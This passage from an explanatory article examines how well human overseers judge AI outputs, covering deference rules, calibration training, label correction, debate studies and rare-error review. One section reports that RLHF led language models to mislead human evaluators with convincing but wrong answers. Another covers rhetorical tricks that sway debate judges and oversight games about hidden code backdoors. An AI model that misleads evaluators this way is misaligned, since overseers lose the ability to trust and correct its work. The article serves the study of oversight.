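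If the coach's accuracy were known, solving the formula for p would correct for unrelated mistakes. For the second row, this gives (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80, which is the correct 80%. But for the fourth row it gives 100%, because the person and the AI make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes could easily come from a common misconception, or from the person having learned the subject from the AI.

The last row shows the most harmful case, where the coach would reward users for always deferring to the AI, a habit it should help them notice. Such a user gets a perfect score and learns to be certain, although one answer in ten is wrong.

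For work without an immediate answer, the coach would need results from elsewhere that may take months to arrive, such as a later biopsy or the outcome of a forecast. Ngai and Gilbert suggest reminding people of their original confidence when the result comes in, because their memory of it will have shifted.

The cases with known results in real work are also unlikely to be typical. Doctors, for example, order biopsies mainly for growths that look suspicious. A calibration curve based on biopsies would show how often their suspicions were justified, but give almost no information about the growths they were confident enough to leave alone.

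## What a human overseer's calibration changes

Some people have to approve or reject an AI system's work. A radiologist signs off on a scan that software has already read, and an engineer approves code that an AI agent has written. These overseers get the most cases right if they follow the rule described earlier, overruling the AI when their own answer is more likely to be right and accepting its answer otherwise.

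### When to overrule

Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 40 cases the reviewer has good evidence and is right in 70% of them. In the other 60 the reviewer's evidence is weak, and the reviewer is right in 30% of them.

| Policy | Right in the 40 | Right in the 60 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always overrule the AI | 28 | 18 | 46 |
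| Always defer to the AI | 12 | 42 | 54 |
| Overrule only in the 40 | 28 | 42 | 70 |

A reviewer who knows only that they are right in 46% of these disagreements will always defer. They are perfectly calibrated if they say "46%" every time, but by always deferring they miss 16 of the 70 right answers they could have had.

Training that only lowers confidence can therefore turn a stubborn reviewer into one who always defers. Whether this happens depends on how well the reviewer could already tell strong evidence from weak. The two reviewers in the table both start out 26 points overconfident on average, and training lowers their confidence in every answer by 26 points.

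| Reviewer | Confidence before | Right before | Confidence after | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same confidence on every case | 72% | 46 | 46% | 54 |
| More confident with good evidence | 90% on the 40, 60% on the 60 | 46 | 64% on the 40, 34% on the 60 | 70 |

The second reviewer could already tell their correct judgments from their incorrect ones well enough, but overconfidence hid this ability. If training lowered their confidence by more than 40 points, however, they too would always defer.

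Overseers can also go wrong by using the confidence they had before they saw the AI's answer. If a person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, the person's chance of being right when the two disagree on a yes/no question is:

p × (1 − a) / (p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a)

If a person is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the person is right in 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%, of the cases where they disagree. A reviewer who was perfectly calibrated at 80% before seeing the AI's answer, and stays 80% sure after the AI disagrees, will overrule it too often.

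### Who gains from an AI's advice

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who judge their own ability accurately gain more from an AI's help. The researchers showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each one was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's estimate. The other 239 always worked alone, and neither group was told the right answers.

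The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and its advice raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The researchers measured each participant's accuracy, and the gap between their average confidence and accuracy, on the photographs shown without advice. The next table gives the gains from advice that the researchers' regression implies for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure.

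| Accuracy when working alone | Gain if well calibrated | Gain if poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 points | 7 points |
| High | 5 points | 3 points |

Overconfident people did worse mainly on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people mainly on those where it was wrong. We would expect this if overconfident people ignored good advice and less confident people followed bad advice.

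Caplin and colleagues did not train anyone, so something other than calibration may explain why well-calibrated people gained more. Greater skill is an unlikely explanation, because calibration made no significant difference to the accuracy of people who never saw the AI. Adjusting for scores on a reasoning test also made little difference to the result.

However, about 80% of the participants were overconfident. For most of them, being better calibrated meant being less confident at the same accuracy. The AI was also so good that 68% of the people who received its advice would have done better by copying it every time. General modesty could therefore explain much of the benefit, and with a weaker AI the same modesty might have done harm.

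The researchers also estimated how calibration affects inequality. People at the 75th and 25th percentiles of predicted accuracy were 5.8 points apart without AI and 3.9 points apart with it. If everyone had been perfectly calibrated, the gap with AI would have been 2.3 points, because the least accurate people also tended to be the worst calibrated. This estimate assumes that people whose calibration improved would gain as much as people who were already well calibrated.

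### Human judgements as training data

People also oversee AI systems before anyone uses them, by labelling training examples. Badly calibrated labels can make the resulting system worse.

In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked novices to estimate the probability that white blood cells were blasts, the same task as in the experiment with the cautious AI. The 360 people in the analysis were very overconfident. When they said 0%, about 28% of the cells were blasts, and when they said 100%, only 68% were.

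The researchers corrected people's judgements without trying to teach them anything. They fitted the linear in log-odds model to 20 of each person's judgements on cells with known answers, then used the resulting curve to correct that person's other judgements. They averaged the judgements of each image into a single label and trained image classifiers on the labels.

| Judgements per image | Label accuracy, uncorrected → corrected | Accuracy of the trained AI, uncorrected → corrected |
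|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.5% → 77.8% | 81.1% → 84.9% |
| 9 | 76.6% → 81.3% | 82.7% → 86.0% |
| All (74 on average) | 81.6% → 85.1% | 86.0% → 86.9% |

The correction left individual accuracy almost unchanged (65.3% before and 65.4% after). It improved the averages because correcting each person separately moved overconfident people's judgements towards 50%, where they had less influence.

Six judgements per person gave most of the benefit, with label accuracy of 84.8% compared with 85.2% for ten. A coach would need hundreds of answers to estimate one person's calibration curve precisely, but errors in individual curves matter less when many people's judgements are averaged.

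An organization could correct its overseers' stated confidence in the same way, without training them, though this would not improve their discrimination.

*Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems* found that AI systems trained on corrected probabilities were more accurate and agreed more with experts. It also found a trade-off between an AI's calibration and how closely its uncertainty matches people's. The cautious AI in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* was one of these systems.

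### Evaluators whom AI output misleads

The AI's answers in the examples so far were not designed to persuade anyone. But developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. A model can earn this reward with a correct answer, but also with a wrong answer that seems correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF made models more convincing without making them more correct. On programming tasks, the share of outputs that human evaluators judged wrongly rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. These extra mistakes came mainly with 75% confidence, while on a question-answering task evaluators marked more wrong arguments as correct with 100% confidence. When models trained on a better reward were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward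 caused the problem.

Evaluators who recheck only the answers they doubt will miss such mistakes, because they feel sure those answers are right. Good calibration on ordinary questions might not help either, if it depends on cues, such as clear writing, that a model has learned to produce whether or not its answer is right.

Debate is one proposed remedy. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, so each AI has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong.

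In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which the judges beat only after debate. After consultancy, they were significantly overconfident in the answers they felt surest about. Some of the improvement after debate may reflect more correct answers rather than better calibration.

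Two experiments from October 2026 had conflicting results on whether a judge's confidence is informative after a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, but did not improve with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return towards chance.

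In this experiment, 61% of the judges who had read a debate about their question answered correctly. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% did. High confidence therefore helped to identify correct answers, but if the ratings are read as percentages, the highly confident judges were still overconfident by at least 10 points.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read and judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. About half of all judges chose the real culprit, and the 107 most confident judges did no better. In the debates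 with a trick, more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the side that used it.

The choice of material may explain the difference. Mystery stories are written to mislead, and Liu and colleagues picked as the second suspect the innocent character whom readers most often thought guilty. A judge could feel very sure because the wrong suspect looked so suspicious. The study used only four stories, and accuracy ranged from 29% on one to 72% on another. The tricks were also stronger than average, since the researchers kept only debates in which a trick had swayed at least one AI judge.

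Spotting the trick did not make people more accurate. Judges who correctly identified which side was using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. But 52% of them named the right culprit, about the same as the 51% of other judges who did. General suspicion of an AI, like general doubt about oneself, can lead people away from right answers as well as wrong ones. It did so here because the side using the trick was telling the truth in half of the debates.

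### When the AI is more accurate than its overseer

Whether people or AI systems have better judgement now depends on the task. In forecasting they are about equal. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points.

AI systems are further behind humans at judging research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. So an overseer who has learned to defer to AI on forecasts would be wrong to defer to its judgments of safety research.

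As an AI gets better at a task, its overseer's confidence in individual answers affects fewer decisions. Li and Steyvers derive how accurate the best possible combination would be. In their simplest case, a person has the same chance h of being right on every question and knows it. The AI is right with probability a, and d is how far apart its confidence in right and wrong answers is, in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. The combined accuracy is:

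h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = (log-odds of h − log-odds of a) / d − d / 2

The person rejects a share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong ones, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The first part of the formula covers questions on which the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers the AI's right answers that they accept.

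The table shows the formula's results for a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI whose confidence clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones (d = 2, an AUC of 0.92).

| AI's accuracy | Questions on which the person should keep their answer | Combined accuracy | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | 86.2% | 11.2 points |
| 90% | 10.5% | 93.1% | 3.1 points |
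| 99% | 0.4% | 99.1% | 0.1 points |

When an AI is right 99% of the time, even perfect self-knowledge on the overseer's part adds almost nothing to average accuracy. The overseer only needs to know that the AI is better, and can then accept nearly all of its answers. The formula assumes that the overseer is equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong. The overseer would add more if they noticed different things from the AI, and less if they missed the same things.

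Oversight may also become harder for reasons that calibration can't fix. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues studied oversight in four games in 2025, including one about hidden backdoors in code. At a given skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system, debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

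### Rare errors and work that is hard to check

Some mistakes are far worse than others, but they all count equally in the case for deferring to a better AI. If approving a harmful action is k times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the overseer should block whenever the chance of harm is above 1 / (k + 1).

Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The reviewer suspects 80 of the harmful ones and 990 of the harmless ones. Only 80 of these 1,070 suspicions are right, or about 7%.

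| Cost of approving a harmful action, relative to blocking a harmless one | Block if the chance of harm is above | What to do when suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | Approve |
| 99 times | 1% | Block |

A reviewer who thinks their suspicions are usually right will block in both situations. One who has learned only that their suspicions are usually wrong may approve in both and let through 80 harmful actions they had noticed. To act correctly, the reviewer has to know that a suspicion has about a 7% chance of being right, not just that the chance is low.

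People are poorly calibrated at this end of the scale. When the novices said there was a 0% chance that a cell was a blast, it often was one. People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for blasts among other blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51% of them, even though they knew the percentage.

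Adding reviewers made this worse. If each of three people catches an error with probability q, and their judgements are independent, a majority catches it with probability:

q³ + 3 × q² × (1 − q)

When each reviewer catches 40% of the errors, a majority vote catches only 35%. Adding reviewers improves a majority vote only if each one catches more than half of the errors.

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Blasts made up 20% of the cells that needed labels. These were mixed with practice cells, for which people saw the right answer. When half of the practice cells were blasts, people missed fewer blasts among the cells that needed labels than when 20% were, but they raised more false alarms.

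Correcting people's stated probabilities also helped, but only when the researchers corrected the group's average as well. With 20% blasts among the practice cells, labels based on yes/no answers missed 28% of blasts, while labels based on probabilities with both corrections missed about 9% and had a false alarm rate of about 3%. Correcting each person's probabilities without correcting the average raised individuals' miss rate from 35–40% to about 60%. A likely reason is that when blasts are rare and the evidence is weak, a calibrated probability is usually below 50%, which the researchers counted as "not a blast". Calibrated reviewers will still miss most rare errors if they flag only cases they think are more likely than not to be errors.

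Rare errors also give overseers little to learn from. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 100 cases a week, they will see an error about once every ten weeks, and may never find out that it was an error. Planting known errors among the real cases would give overseers more practice. The labelling experiment suggests that this would make them more alert but also lead to more false alarms.

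When work is hard to check, overseers may have little to judge it by except how convincing it looks. Calibration can then help them recognize when to get more evidence instead of choosing between their own answer and the AI's. In the example of the 100 disagreements, suppose the reviewer could send cases to a specialist who is right 90% of the time. Sending the 60 cases with weak evidence would raise the number of right answers from 70 to 82. A reviewer who says "46%" about every case is just as well calibrated, but would not know which 60 to send.
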